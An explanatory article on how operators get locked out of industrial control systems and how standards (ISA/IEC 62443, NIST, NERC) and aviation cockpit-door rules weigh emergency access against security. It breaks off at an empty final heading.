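# Access Lockout and Emergency Access in Automated Control Systems

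## How control systems come to lock people out

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) reported that in late July 2026 intruders reached small industrial computers at US water utilities over the internet and changed the computers' passwords, which locked out the utilities' operators.

A lockout occurs when a person entitled to act on a system cannot get in, whatever the cause. In an office, it usually delays somebody's work by a morning. In the automated control systems that run water plants, power grids, factories and vehicles, it can leave pumps running with the person responsible for them unable to stop them. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from office information technology (IT). It needs locks because anyone who can command a pump can cause a flood. But a lock checks for a password, card or key, not whether somebody has a good reason to be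 there, so a stranger can get in with the right password while an operator without it is locked out, even in an emergency.

### The parts of a control system

A household thermostat, the comparison used in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (2026), has most of the parts of a control system on a small scale. It reads the temperature and controls the heating. In a water plant, a sensor measures a quantity such as the level in a tank. A controller (PLC, for programmable logic controller) is a small industrial computer that compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a pump motor, carries out the command, the level changes, and the sensor measures again. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the US standards institute's handbook on the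 subject, calls this a control loop. Loops repeat every few milliseconds or every few minutes, depending on the process, without human action.

People interact with the system at two other points, the operator console and the engineering workstation. The operator console (HMI, for human-machine interface) is the screen where the operator, the person responsible for the process, monitors and controls it. It may be beside the machinery or in a control centre many miles away that polls each site every few seconds or every minute. The engineering workstation is the computer engineers use to write the controller's program and load it. The two give different kinds of access, since an operator at the console can lower the target level from 3 metres to 2.5, while an engineer at the workstation can change the rule the controller uses to respond to the level.

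Some plants add a safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. On a tank, this could be a second level switch that shuts the inlet regardless of what the ordinary controller does. Safety systems traditionally shared nothing with the control system, so that a fault in one could not disable the other, but some newer designs exchange data between the two.

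The operator comes between the controller and the safety system. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016), a paper by two process engineers, divides the operator's job in an emergency into four steps: detect, understand, decide and act. For example, when an alarm sounds for a rising tank level, the operator checks other instruments to see whether the tank is really filling or the sensor has broken, chooses between stopping the pump and diverting the flow, and gives the command. If the console can't carry it out, someone goes to the equipment and turns a handwheel. Engineers call this last resort manual control, meaning that people run the equipment by hand, without the control software. Every other action goes through the console and is subject to any lock on it.

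### Who you are and what you may do

Access control involves two checks that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who someone is, by something they know (a password), have (a card or a key) or are (a fingerprint). Authorisation determines what that person may do, so someone can pass authentication and still be refused an action. Permissions usually depend on role: an operator may change set points, an engineer may load programs, and an administrator decides who holds which role. The administrator looks after accounts and settings and may never have run the plant.

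Both checks take time even when they work. Stouffer and colleagues warn that the seconds an operator spends typing credentials at a console may delay the response to an emergency. The checks can also lock out legitimate users, even if the failure to recognise them is brief. Industrial workers wear gloves and safety glasses and handle chemicals, all of which can interfere with fingerprint readers or eye scanners.

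### How an entitled person ends up outside

The most familiar cause of lockout is a limit on failed logins. Kumar (2021) drafted a list of security requirements for CIP, an open-source software base for industrial products, based on the international standard for the security of control-system components. One requirement is that the product must cap the number of failed attempts and then lock the account "either temporarily for some time or permanently", with an administrator able to unlock it. A temporary lockout ends after a set time, but a hard lockout lasts until an administrator or a reset procedure removes it, so its length depends on how quickly somebody can find the administrator.

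A temporary lockout of 30 minutes after every five wrong passwords limits an attacker to only 240 guesses a day on one account. But anyone who can reach the login screen can trigger the lockout on purpose. The US government text reproduced in CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts* gives this as the reason most automatic lockouts are temporary.

Kumar's list also calls for a session lock, which locks a screen after a configurable period without use until the user or an administrator unlocks it. This is sensible in an office, but a control room operator may leave a console alone for hours because the process is running well, so the lock is likely to be on when something goes wrong. The plant does not always choose the setting, either. Stouffer and colleagues describe how a login by somebody other than the operator can apply central policies to a console, including an automatic logoff and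 a replacement administrator password, unless the plant has listed that machine as an exception.

Missing permissions can lock operators out of controls even after they log in. For example, an operator might see a tank filling but have a role that allows viewing the pump and not stopping it. This results from least privilege, a sound security principle that gives each role only the permissions its daily work requires. Whoever defined the roles may not have considered what operators would need in an emergency.

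Many controllers have a mode switch, sometimes with a physical key, that blocks changes to the program and settings when it is in the "Run" position. Stouffer and colleagues advise leaving it there except during programming. An engineer who has to change the program in a hurry must then be at the controller, with the key if there is one. A controller may also have a password, and many control systems have no way to recover a lost one. Rockwell Automation (2026), which makes the controllers that the July intruders targeted, published a procedure for clearing the password on one model, the MicroLogix 1400. Somebody on site cuts the power, disconnects the battery, powers the unit up until it shows a fault, powers it down again and reconnects the battery. This also erases the program and the network address, so the plant has to reload the program from a copy kept elsewhere.

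Large sites often keep accounts on a central identity server so that they do not have to manage passwords on each machine. If the server or the network connection to it goes down, nobody new can log in to a console that depends on it, even with a correct password. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) advises plants never to connect their identity system directly to the office one, mainly because attackers use such links to cross between the two. The separation also stops an office outage from causing a lockout in the control room.

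Doors work in much the same way. A card reader sends the card's data to a door controller, and an access server approves or denies entry. If that server is in a cloud data centre, a broken internet link can lock a technician out of a pump house, unless the door controller keeps its own copy of the access list.

All of these happen without malice. The remaining cause is an attacker changing the credentials. This was easy for the July intruders on some controllers, where Rockwell Automation reports that they turned on passwords the owners had never set.

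### Fail open and fail closed

Locks break and lose power, so their designers have to decide beforehand whether a failed lock will let people through (fail open) or keep them out (fail closed). A fire exit has to fail open, because trapping people in a burning building is far worse than letting a thief in during a power cut. A vault door fails closed, because it is there to stop thieves and access to the money can wait until morning.

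A control room resembles both. Somebody may need to get at the console within minutes to prevent a disaster, and somebody else might use the same console to cause one. The choice comes up wherever a login depends on something that can fail. When the identity server stops answering, a console that accepts a password stored on the machine itself leans towards failing open, and a console that turns everybody away fails closed. (Process engineers use the same two words for valves, with a different meaning: a valve that "fails closed" shuts off the flow when it loses power.)

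Failed-login limits and session locks can keep an operator out while working exactly as configured, so the choice between failing open and failing closed doesn't apply to them. A plant whose doors fail open can still lock an operator out of its control system over a mistyped password.

### When a delay turns into harm

Whether a lockout matters depends on how much time the process leaves. Process safety time is the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody and nothing intervenes. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, puts it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function is not performed. It belongs to the process alone, as Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* notes from the standard for safety systems, so no login policy can lengthen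 it. Harm follows when

time to notice + time to get in + time to act > process safety time

Akintoye and Harrow estimate the right-hand side by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by how fast the reading changes. They then check the answer in a simulation, because real processes seldom change at a steady rate. They measure time from the alarm, whereas the formal definition measures it from the fault. Either works if the time to notice is measured from the same point.

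This example uses invented numbers. A level sensor fails and a fill pump keeps running. The tank has 24 cubic metres of room left and gains 2 cubic metres a minute, so it overflows in 12 minutes. The operator notices after 2 minutes and needs 1 minute at the console to stop the pump, which leaves 9 minutes to get into the system. In the two locked cases, the operator is in a hurry and mistypes the password until the account locks.

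| Console | Notice | Get in | Act | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute temporary lockout | 2 min | 30 min | 1 min | 33 min | overflows for 21 minutes, 42 m³ spilled |
| Hard lockout, administrator 40 minutes away | 2 min | 40 min | 1 min | 43 min | overflows for 31 minutes, 62 m³ spilled |
| Console that never locks | 2 min | 0 min | 1 min | 3 min | pump stops with 9 minutes to spare |

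The never-locking console is clearly the best here, but that result depends on the tank taking 12 minutes to fill. If it took an hour, all three consoles would let the operator act in time. If it took two and a half minutes, none would, and only an automatic shutoff could prevent an overflow. The temporary lockout decides the outcome only when the operator has between 3 and 33 minutes. Even in this example, a 5-minute lock would have been harmless (2 + 5 + 1 = 8 minutes), and a handwheel six minutes' walk away would also have been quick enough (9 minutes in all). The table also omits the risk that the lock is meant to prevent, which is that somebody else walks up to the open console and starts the pump.

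A careful designer would not have relied on the operator to protect this tank. Akintoye and Harrow cite a guideline that an alarm should give the operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond if it is to count as a safety measure. In a chemical plant design, they modelled an overheating compressor, a column under too much pressure and a column running dry. The operator had much less time than that in all three cases, so they concluded that an operator answering an alarm could not count as protection in any of them. A 30-minute lockout would use up the full 20 to 30 minutes before the operator could act.

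Automatic shutoffs can also fail. At the Buncefield oil depot in Britain, a faulty level sensor kept a tank's high-level alarm from reaching the operator, and the independent switch that should have cut the flow also failed. The tank overflowed, and an explosion followed. No lockout was involved, but accidents like this are why few engineers are willing to stop relying on the operator as a line of defence.

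### Four views

People who design, secure and run these systems divide into roughly four camps over what to do.

Some people would never lock operators out of a console that serves an essential function, meaning one needed to keep people, the environment and the equipment safe and the process available. They would leave it open to whoever is on shift and rely on walls, guards and isolated networks to keep strangers away. Others want strong authentication on every way in, including the control room, because they expect intruders using an open console to do more damage than lockouts would. A third group would keep strict locks for ordinary days but add a monitored emergency route, known as break-glass access. The plant prepares this route in advance, any use of it raises an alarm, and somebody reviews that use afterwards. A fourth group would handle emergencies outside the software, with stop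 buttons, hand valves and independent safety systems that make the plant safe without any login.

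## The case for never locking an operator out

Control engineers begin with the physical harm that can result when something goes wrong in a plant. An operator who loses command of a boiler may have people standing next to it, whereas an intruder in an accounts department steals money or private data. *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from the industry alliance ISAGCA, lists danger to workers and the public, environmental damage and equipment damage among the consequences that are rare in office systems.

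On this view, an operator who can see and command the process is part of what keeps the plant safe, so anything that can take that ability away is a hazard. Engineers should treat it like a valve that might stick, and either design it out or show that the risk is acceptable. A failed-login lock is hard to justify by that standard. Operators are most likely to mistype a password when hurried and frightened, so the lock tends to shut them out during emergencies. The plant also carries this risk every day to guard against an intruder who may never come.

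### The rule for whole systems

The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional association of control engineers, has written this argument into the ISA/IEC 62443 series of standards, which it develops jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Part 3-3 covers complete control systems, and Part 4-2 covers the products that go into them.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Industrial Communication Networks*, a synopsis of India's edition of Part 3-3, gives the principle behind the rule, which is that a plant should avoid any security measure with even the "potential" to interrupt its essential work, and that this work includes responding to emergencies. The word "potential" makes this a demanding test, because a lock can fail it without ever having locked anyone out. The synopsis adds that office security measures, as organisations often deploy them, have this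 potential.

Clause 4 of Part 3-3 makes the principle a requirement. *Evaluation planning for the asset owner*, a guide from ISA's certification programme, ISASecure, summarises it as "Access control shall not prevent the operation of essential functions". Under the same clause, a plant may not lock out accounts that essential functions depend on, even temporarily. A 30-minute lock on the account used to stop a fill pump would break this rule.

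The definition of essential functions covers safety systems, the control function, and the operator's ability to see and command the equipment. Engineers call the corresponding failures loss of protection, loss of control and loss of view. If a console still runs the pumps but shows a login box instead of the tank levels, that is a loss of view, even though nothing has broken.

The rule has two limits. ISAGCA's *Zero Trust Outcomes Using ISA/IEC 62443 Standards* (2024) notes that a security measure may affect essential functions if a risk assessment supports it, so a plant could still justify a lock on a particular console. Each plant also decides which functions are essential, and one that calls everything essential will end up with no locks. The introductions to both parts give engineering support as a function that some facilities may not count as essential. A plant that leaves it out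 can lock its engineering workstations as strictly as it likes without ever locking out an operator.

### A lock that products must have and plants may leave off

Kumar based a list of product requirements on ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 4-2* (2018). The limit on failed logins in that list is the standard's requirement CR 1.11. Every product with a login must be able to enforce it at all four of the standard's security levels, from protection against accidental misuse to protection against skilled and well-funded attackers. This seems at first to contradict Part 3-3, but the guidance under the requirement advises that automatic denial at operator workstations "should not be used when immediate operator responses are required in emergency situations".

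The requirement and the advice are compatible because the first applies to the manufacturer and the second to the plant. A product "shall provide the capability" to lock an account, but the guidance describes a limit on attempts that "may" apply and explains what happens "if enabled". Suppose a company sells console software that can lock an account for 30 minutes after five wrong passwords. The product meets the requirement once a tester confirms that the lock works. A refinery can then buy it, turn the lock off for its control room operators, leave it on for its engineers' workstations, and still follow the standard.

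If a product arrives with the lock on, someone at the plant has to turn it off, or the operators will have a lock that ISA advises against. Some manufacturers warn their customers, though this only helps if someone at the plant reads the warning. The help pages for PLCnext, a platform for industrial controllers, say that blocking a user after wrong passwords may not suit every plant, because it would also block that user in an emergency.

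A central identity server usually locks the account and not the machine, so wrong guesses at a remote login page can lock the same account at the control room console. Turning off the limit on login attempts at the console wouldn't prevent this. The plant could instead give the control room an account that works nowhere else. Similarly, ISA notes that if people can log in interactively to an account that a critical service uses, somebody can use that to block the service.

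Another requirement, CR 1.1, is that products must be able to identify and authenticate every human user. ISA adds that this "should not hamper fast, local emergency actions", where "local" means that the person acting is at the equipment. The guidance allows several people to share one identity based on their role or group, and a person's location to count as part of the proof of who they are. From the second security level upwards, the product must be able to tell individuals apart, and from the third it must support multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a card. These too are capabilities the product must have, and the plant sets its own policy on using them.

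### What the 2026 draft would change

In February 2026 the European standards body CENELEC published a draft amendment to Part 4-2 for comment. The draft, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), is meant to align the standard with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, so that manufacturers can use the standard to show that they comply with the act. The draft keeps CR 1.11 but changes some of the wording around it.

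| Subject | 2018 text | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on failed logins | Configurable | "Reasonable or configurable" |
| Automatic denial where operators must respond at once | "Should not be used" at operator workstations | "Not recommended" for components |
| How an evaluator judges the product | No criteria in the requirement | The product denies access once the limit is reached |
| Login in an emergency | Should not hamper fast local action | An administrator may disable login where physical access is controlled |
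| Clause 4 of Part 3-3 | Products must follow it | Products must follow constraints of this kind, with clause 4 as an example |

The new test matters more than the change from "should not be used" to "not recommended", because "should" already marks a recommendation in standards of this kind. A product that raised an alarm after too many failed attempts but never denied access would fail the test at every security level. The word "reasonable" could also cause trouble for plants. As drafted, a manufacturer could build in a fixed limit of ten attempts and pass, and the plant might then have no setting to change. The 2018 text at least guaranteed plants a limit they could raise.

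On the other hand, the draft helps supporters of open consoles by stating explicitly what the 2018 text only implies, that an authorised user may disable login altogether in a physically access-controlled place "to support critical operations". If that survives into the final version, a manufacturer could offer a control room mode with no login and cite the standard. Oddly, the draft drops an instruction for manufacturers to consider what happens when a central account system becomes unavailable.

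### The American rules

Stouffer and colleagues annotate the US government's general catalogue of security controls with advice on applying each one to operational technology. In their note on failed logins (control AC-7), they observe that many plants run continuously, with operators logged in the whole time. Instead of a lock, they suggest recording every failed attempt and alerting security staff when the count passes the limit. They keep the lock for accounts and machines that continuous operation doesn't need, such as administrator accounts and engineering workstations. They also mention a "log-over" function, which lets the incoming operator at a shift change log in over the outgoing operator's session so that the screen never goes blank.

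NIST's note on device locks (AC-11) advises against session locks on some operator consoles where an emergency would need an immediate response. The plant can compensate by putting the display in a room that only authorised people can enter.

The catalogue allows an organisation to leave out automatic lockout for the sake of availability. According to the copy of AC-7 published by Open Security Architecture, an organisation that does so should consider a combination of other measures against password guessing.

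The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes mandatory security standards for power companies, which can face fines for breaking them. Part 5.7 of requirement R5 in its standard CIP-007 requires companies, where technically feasible, either to limit failed login attempts or to generate alerts after a certain number of them. The guidance published with the standard warns against locking accounts that companies need to keep the electricity grid running, and recommends alerts for those accounts. This is probably the best evidence that never locking operators out is workable, because a regulator with strong reason to fear intruders decided that an alert could replace a lock.

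### What takes the place of the lock

The advantage of an alarm over a lock is that a person decides what happens next. With the overfilling tank, where a 30-minute lock led to a flood, an alarm would let the operator keep trying. The fifth wrong password sends a message to a security engineer, and the operator gets in on the sixth attempt a few seconds later. The engineer phones the control room, hears about the tank and closes the alert. If nobody in the control room has been trying to log in, the engineer can cut the connection the guesses are coming from.

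Using an alarm instead of a lockout only works if someone responds to it, so the choice between them depends partly on staffing. A grid control centre has people on duty all night, but a small water utility may have one person, who is at home asleep. An alarm may give the utility no protection until morning, by which time a patient attacker could have made a great many guesses.

Plants that want to avoid logins during a shift often use a role account. The console stays logged in as "operator", and whoever is on duty uses it. Physical access control replaces the password. ISA gives the example of a control room protected by "guards, gates and guns", which limits access to a known group of people and compensates for the system's inability to identify each of them. Guards check identities at the door before an emergency, when there is time to do it.

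A console that obeys whoever is in the room conflicts with zero trust, a popular approach to security that never trusts a person or device just because of where they are. ISAGCA recommends zero trust for industrial systems, but it advises against introducing security measures that would stop essential functions and leave operators unable to see or control the process. It also accepts that constant checking may not be feasible in a plant. An advocate of zero trust might reply that people can also get past guards, and that the checks could run on everything else.

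A less drastic option is to leave the display open and ask for a login only before a command. Operators can then detect and diagnose a problem without logging in, and tell someone at the equipment which valve to turn. For failed logins, AC-7 similarly lists a mode with limited capabilities as an alternative to full lockout. After five wrong passwords, for example, the screen could drop to viewing only. This prevents loss of view but not loss of control, so if the pump has to stop within two minutes and the nearest handwheel is ten minutes away, the operator can't prevent a flood.

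This argument applies to people at the console, and its supporters usually accept much stricter rules for remote users. For remote access, ISAGCA describes multifactor authentication, a check on the user's computer, encrypted traffic, and permission to reach only the devices the user needs. MITRE ATT&CK's *Account Use Policies* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and defences, recommends login lockouts against intruders who come in through remote services, but advises plants to consider the effect on safety and availability. The stricter treatment is reasonable because anyone in the world can try a remote login, whereas using the console requires physical access. A person in the control room can also still act when a remote account locks.

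The last point fails where the remote user is the operator, as at an unstaffed pumping station run from a distant control centre. ISA defines remote access as access from outside the perimeter of a zone, a group of equipment with a common security boundary. A plant can therefore draw the boundary around both the pumping station and its control centre, and treat the operator as local. This makes sense if the link between the two sites is private and well protected. If the link runs over the public internet, the plant has given an attacker the same lenient access rules as its own staff.

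### What a shared account hides

The main objection is that misuse of an open console is hard to trace to a person. Suppose twelve operators share one account that is always logged in, and someone opens a valve that should have stayed shut. The log shows only that "operator" opened it, so it could have been any of the twelve or anyone else in the room. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the Australian government's cybersecurity agency, tells organisations to make every user uniquely identifiable so that they can trace actions to people, and to control shared accounts strictly.

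An alarm that counts failed logins, used in place of a lockout, also cannot detect misuse of a console that is already logged in. A contractor alone in the control room for five minutes has all the operator's powers, and so does an intruder who finds a remote desktop program that someone left running on the console. Neither has to guess a password, so the alarm does not go off.

Supporters reply that a plant can identify operators without making identification a condition of acting. It can keep a shift roster, log the door and put a camera in the room. It can also ask operators to tap a badge on the console, and have the console carry out commands whether or not the badge reader works. Clause 4 of Part 3-3 applies the same principle, since it doesn't allow the recording of operator actions to slow the system down significantly. A malicious operator would have a valid password and would get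 through any login. The login would record a name, which may deter some people, but it wouldn't stop the operator from opening a valve.

That answer works well for operators but less well for contractors. A password would have been a real obstacle to a lone contractor at an open console. The protection in ISA's example comes from guards and a known group of people, so a plant that leaves its consoles open and also lets visitors wander in lacks that protection. Keeping the engineering workstation locked limits the damage, because an intruder at the console can't rewrite a controller's program. But the intruder could still cause a flood if the console can start the pumps.

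The objection about remote desktop programs is harder to answer. Physical entry to the control room proves identity only if there is no other way to reach the console. Once an administrator installs a remote support tool, perhaps without telling anyone in the control room, the open account can be reached over the network. A plant that never locks its operators out therefore has to keep checking for new ways into the console.

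The argument is weakest at sites with no staff. A pump house may have a panel with no password, on the theory that the locked door is enough. An operator who drives there in an emergency then depends on the door's card reader instead of a password.

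## The case for strict locks

People who favour strict locks accept that a lock will sometimes keep an operator out at a bad moment, but they object to the remedies. An intruder who finds an open console, a spare password in a drawer or an account that never locks can use it on any day of the year, while the emergency it was meant for may come once in ten years.

Emergencies are also easy to fake. An attacker can phone an administrator, say a tank is about to overflow, and ask for the same access a real operator would. *Flight Deck Security*, an aviation safety reference page, similarly warns that somebody may stage a disturbance in the passenger cabin to distract the pilots, who should then stay where they are and refuse entry.

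An intrusion can also do much more harm than a lockout. In the earlier example, a 30-minute lockout caused a spill of 42 cubic metres from one tank. An intruder at the same console might overfill every tank, or change the chemical dose in a town's drinking water. Suppose an intrusion does 1,000 times as much damage as a harmful lockout (an invented figure). The lock is then worth having if it prevents more than one intrusion for every 1,000 harmful lockouts it causes. Meta explicitly accepted this kind of trade-off after its 2021 outage, when its own security measures slowed the engineers trying to restore service. But few plants know either rate, so two engineers with different guesses can do the same calculation and reach opposite conclusions.

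### Denied unless granted

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for protecting information in computers. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse access unless somebody has expressly granted it. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a review of the list, illustrates this principle with a shop's alarmed emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

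The argument for denying access by default is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose an administrator sets up permissions for forty accounts and forgets one. If the system denies access by default, the forgotten operator can't stop a pump, complains, and gets the permission that afternoon. If it allows access by default and the forgotten account belongs to a contractor who left in the spring, the contractor can still stop the pump. Nobody complains about that, so the mistake stays hidden until someone exploits it.

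Denying access by default works best for permissions that people use often. An operator may need a particular shutoff valve only once in a career, and would then discover a missing permission during the emergency. A plant that denies by default therefore has to test its emergency permissions beforehand. Refusing access to a pump is also more likely to hurt someone than refusing access to a file.

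Supporters of strict locks also distrust alarms as a substitute, because an intruder who gets into a computer may be able to erase the record of the break-in. This is a good argument against relying on logs, but a weaker one against the alerts that some American rules accept in place of a lockout, since the intruder cannot erase a message that has already reached a security engineer's phone.

### What a limit on guesses is worth

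ISA advises against the failed-login limit at some operator workstations, so it matters how much protection a plant loses without it. A limit of five tries every 30 minutes allows 240 guesses a day, or 87,600 a year. The table compares this with an attacker who can make an assumed ten guesses a second, and gives the time needed to try every possibility. On average, the attacker would succeed in half that time.

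| Randomly chosen password | Possibilities | No limit, 10 guesses a second | 5 guesses per 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 17 minutes | 42 days |
| 4 lower-case letters | 456,976 | 13 hours | 5 years |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 28 hours | 11 years |
| 8 lower-case letters | 209 billion | 662 years | 2.4 million years |

The limit makes the attack 3,600 times slower in every row. It matters most for codes stronger than four digits but weaker than eight random letters, because a four-digit code is unsafe even with the limit and eight random letters are mostly safe without it.

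But people seldom choose passwords at random, so an attacker who starts with "password1" and the name of the plant may succeed within the first day's 240 guesses. To reduce this risk, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US standards institute NIST, requires organisations to check every new password against a list of common and stolen ones. The list should cover the passwords an attacker is likely to try before reaching the limit on attempts, and a much longer list adds little protection. NIST also requires at least 15 characters for a password used alone, or 8 if the user must also present something else, such as a code from a device.

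A hard lockout after five failures limits the attacker to five guesses until an administrator unlocks the account. Against a six-digit code, those guesses have a 1 in 200,000 chance of success, compared with almost 9% for a year of guessing under the temporary lockout. But adding two digits to the code cuts that 9% to less than 0.1% without a hard lockout. Against eight random letters, a year of guessing under the temporary lockout has a 1 in 2.4 million chance of success, and an attacker would do better to look for another way in. Slowing the guesses provides most of the protection, and a longer password provides most of the remainder.

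### Locking out somebody else

A hard lockout also gives strangers a way to attack, since five wrong tries shut out anyone whose user name they know. User names are rarely secret, and many follow a pattern such as initial and surname. Fifteen tries would lock out a shift of three operators in less time than it takes to phone the administrator.

A temporary lockout reduces this problem but does not remove it. An attacker can use a simple script to renew the lockout every half hour, which keeps the operators out for almost as long as the script runs. The advantage is that the accounts unlock by themselves within 30 minutes once somebody cuts the attacker's connection.

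Security standards now treat deliberately locking someone out of an account as an attack. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, an entry in a checklist for testing web applications, lists "account lockout attacks" beside password guessing. It suggests temporary locks and increasing delays, and allows up to 100 failed attempts an hour on one account. That is ten times the rate of five per half hour, and enough to try every four-digit code in just over four days.

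NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current US government rules on proving identity online, take a similar approach. The system must allow no more than 100 consecutive failures with one password, code generator or other means of logging in. It then disables it, and the user has to register it again. This is a hard lockout, but after 100 failures instead of five. NIST chose the number to balance the chance of a lucky guess, which is 1 in 10,000 for 100 tries at a six-digit code, against the trouble of recovering an account. Agencies may set a lower limit.

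A script could use up 100 tries in seconds, so NIST suggests ways to stop attackers from locking out the real user. The system can check whether a human is typing, or whether the attempt comes from the user's usual location and network address. It can also make the user wait longer after each failure, for example from 30 seconds up to an hour. If the last 24 waits were an hour each, an attacker would need more than a day to disable the account, which gives security staff time to notice.

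Waits that grow with each failed login suit a control room better than a fixed 30-minute lock, because an operator who mistypes twice may lose only a minute. However, an attacker can push the wait up to an hour, leaving the operator locked out for that time. A plant can avoid this by counting failures at the control room console separately from those arriving over the network.

The limit of 100 applies only to consecutive failures, and a successful login should clear the count. An attacker who makes 99 guesses between an operator's daily logins can therefore make about 36,000 a year without reaching the limit. That is fewer than half the guesses possible under the five-try rule, but still enough that password length matters.

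### Two people for one command

None of this helps if the intruder already has the password or is an employee. For the most dangerous commands, strict designers use dual approval, which requires two people to agree before the system acts. A safe-deposit box that needs both the customer's key and the bank's works the same way.

Part 4-2 of the ISA standard requires products at the highest of the four security levels to support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the process (CR 2.1). ISA's example is changing the set point of a critical process. In a water plant, one operator might ask to raise the chlorine dose, and the controller would keep the old value until a colleague approved the change from a separate account. Someone with one stolen password could not change the dose alone, and the colleague might notice that the first operator had typed 40 instead of 4.0.

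ISA makes an exception to its two-person rule where an immediate response is needed to protect health, safety or the environment, such as an emergency shutdown. Waiting for a second person could then cause the harm that the rule exists to prevent. One person can therefore act alone to make the plant safer, but still needs a second person's agreement to make it more dangerous. This is probably the best answer that supporters of strict locks have to the objection that locks hinder emergency response.

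Requiring a second person to approve changes, but letting one person shut the system down, has two drawbacks. A lone operator on a night shift has nobody to approve a change, so the plant needs either a second person on call or a rule that such changes wait until morning. The more serious drawback is that shutting down isn't always safe. Shutting down a chemical reactor usually protects people, but shutting off a town's water or electricity harms them, and the exception would let one intruder do it.

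### The cockpit door

An aircraft's cockpit door is the fullest test of a strict lock. An aircraft can't stop in flight and someone has to fly it, so many people could die if the door keeps out a pilot or lets in an attacker.

Governments strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French air accident investigators' report on the loss of Germanwings flight 9525, gives the history. A US government team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants judged that the safety risks of a stronger door were small compared with the risk of an intruder reaching the controls. Ministers meeting in Montreal in February 2002 also called for reinforced doors. International rules now require large passenger aircraft to have a door that resists gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and that can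 be locked and unlocked from either pilot's seat.

Cockpit doors are generally designed so that crew members outside ask to enter and a pilot inside lets them in or refuses. Crew members can use an emergency way in if the pilots collapse, but a conscious person inside can refuse that too. If the person inside could not refuse, a hijacker could force a flight attendant to open the door.

On 24 March 2015 the captain of flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit soon after the aircraft reached cruising altitude. Within half a minute the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend. The captain asked to be let back in about four minutes after leaving, six and a half minutes before the crash. The cockpit recorder picked up calls from the cabin, knocking and then violent blows on the door. The co-pilot did not respond to these or to air traffic controllers. The door held, as its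 designers had intended, and the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

The captain was authorized to enter the cockpit, and nobody doubted who he was. BEA concluded that the co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, crashed the aircraft deliberately. It traced the failure mainly to a medical system that relied on pilots to report their own illness. Most of its eleven recommendations concerned pilots' health and medical confidentiality, and none concerned the design of the door. BEA also found that the people who set the rules after 2001 had assumed the threat would come from outside the cockpit and had not fully considered one from inside.

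### What regulators changed

BEA considered several designs that would let a pilot back in against the wishes of the person inside, including fingerprint readers and a key that a pilot takes when leaving. It also considered moving the door so that the toilet was on the cockpit side. It rejected them all, concluding that they weakened security or added cost for little or no security benefit. FlightGlobal reported that European regulators also left the door rules unchanged.

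The German Aviation Association's *Task Force on Airline Safety* (2015) reached the same conclusion after considering nine options, including an override code for the crew and remote unlocking from the ground. The task force, which included airlines, unions and government bodies, assumed that an attack from outside was still the most probable threat. It judged each option partly by whether the final decision on opening the door stayed in the cockpit, as international rules require. That criterion excluded from the start any design that would have let the Germanwings captain in against the co-pilot's will. The task force's recommendation against a short-term change is therefore weak evidence that no better door exists.

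Three days after the crash, the European aviation safety agency EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant comes in and can open the door if something goes wrong. BEA thought a second person might also deter a suicidal pilot, but warned that bringing an extra person into the cockpit is itself a security risk.

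Pilots disliked the recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit. EASA's survey in early 2016 received 3,784 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots, so EASA drew a smaller sample of 268 to keep pilots from dominating the results. EASA's *Summary of survey results on "Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation"* (2016) reports that 165 of the 268 did not think the measures effective and appropriate, 81 did, and 22 had no opinion. Among respondents who saw new risks in the recommendation, the most common complaint was that it harmed security. EASA warned that the results might not represent the industry, and the survey measured opinions rather than incidents. In July 2016 EASA nevertheless relaxed the recommendation and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks.

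On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus with 205 people aboard was flying from Frankfurt to Seville when the captain went to the toilet. The first officer almost immediately had a seizure caused by an undiagnosed condition, according to BAAI's *Single Pilot Operations?*, an article by Malta's accident investigators. The captain returned after eight minutes and at first could not get in, according to *A321, en-route, northeast of Madrid Spain, 2024*, a summary of the case. He had begun to use the emergency access when the first officer, who had been alone for eleven minutes, opened the door by hand. The crew diverted to Madrid. The Spanish investigators recommended reassessing the risk of leaving one pilot alone behind a locked door, according to CIAIAC's *Final Report A321 (D-AISO), en-route, NE of Madrid Spain, 17 February 2024* (2025).

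In May 2026 EASA reinstated its minimum cockpit occupancy recommendation. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) cites the Lufthansa and Germanwings cases, and the experience of airlines in Europe and in countries where the rule is mandatory, including the United States, China and Japan. EASA judged that any risks the rule introduces do not outweigh the risk of a locked-out pilot, though the bulletin gives no incident counts. EASA's recommendation remains voluntary. It doesn't cover cockpits without a spare seat or flights with fewer than two cabin crew, and national authorities can accept another arrangement if the airline shows that it is equally safe.

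### Trusting the person inside

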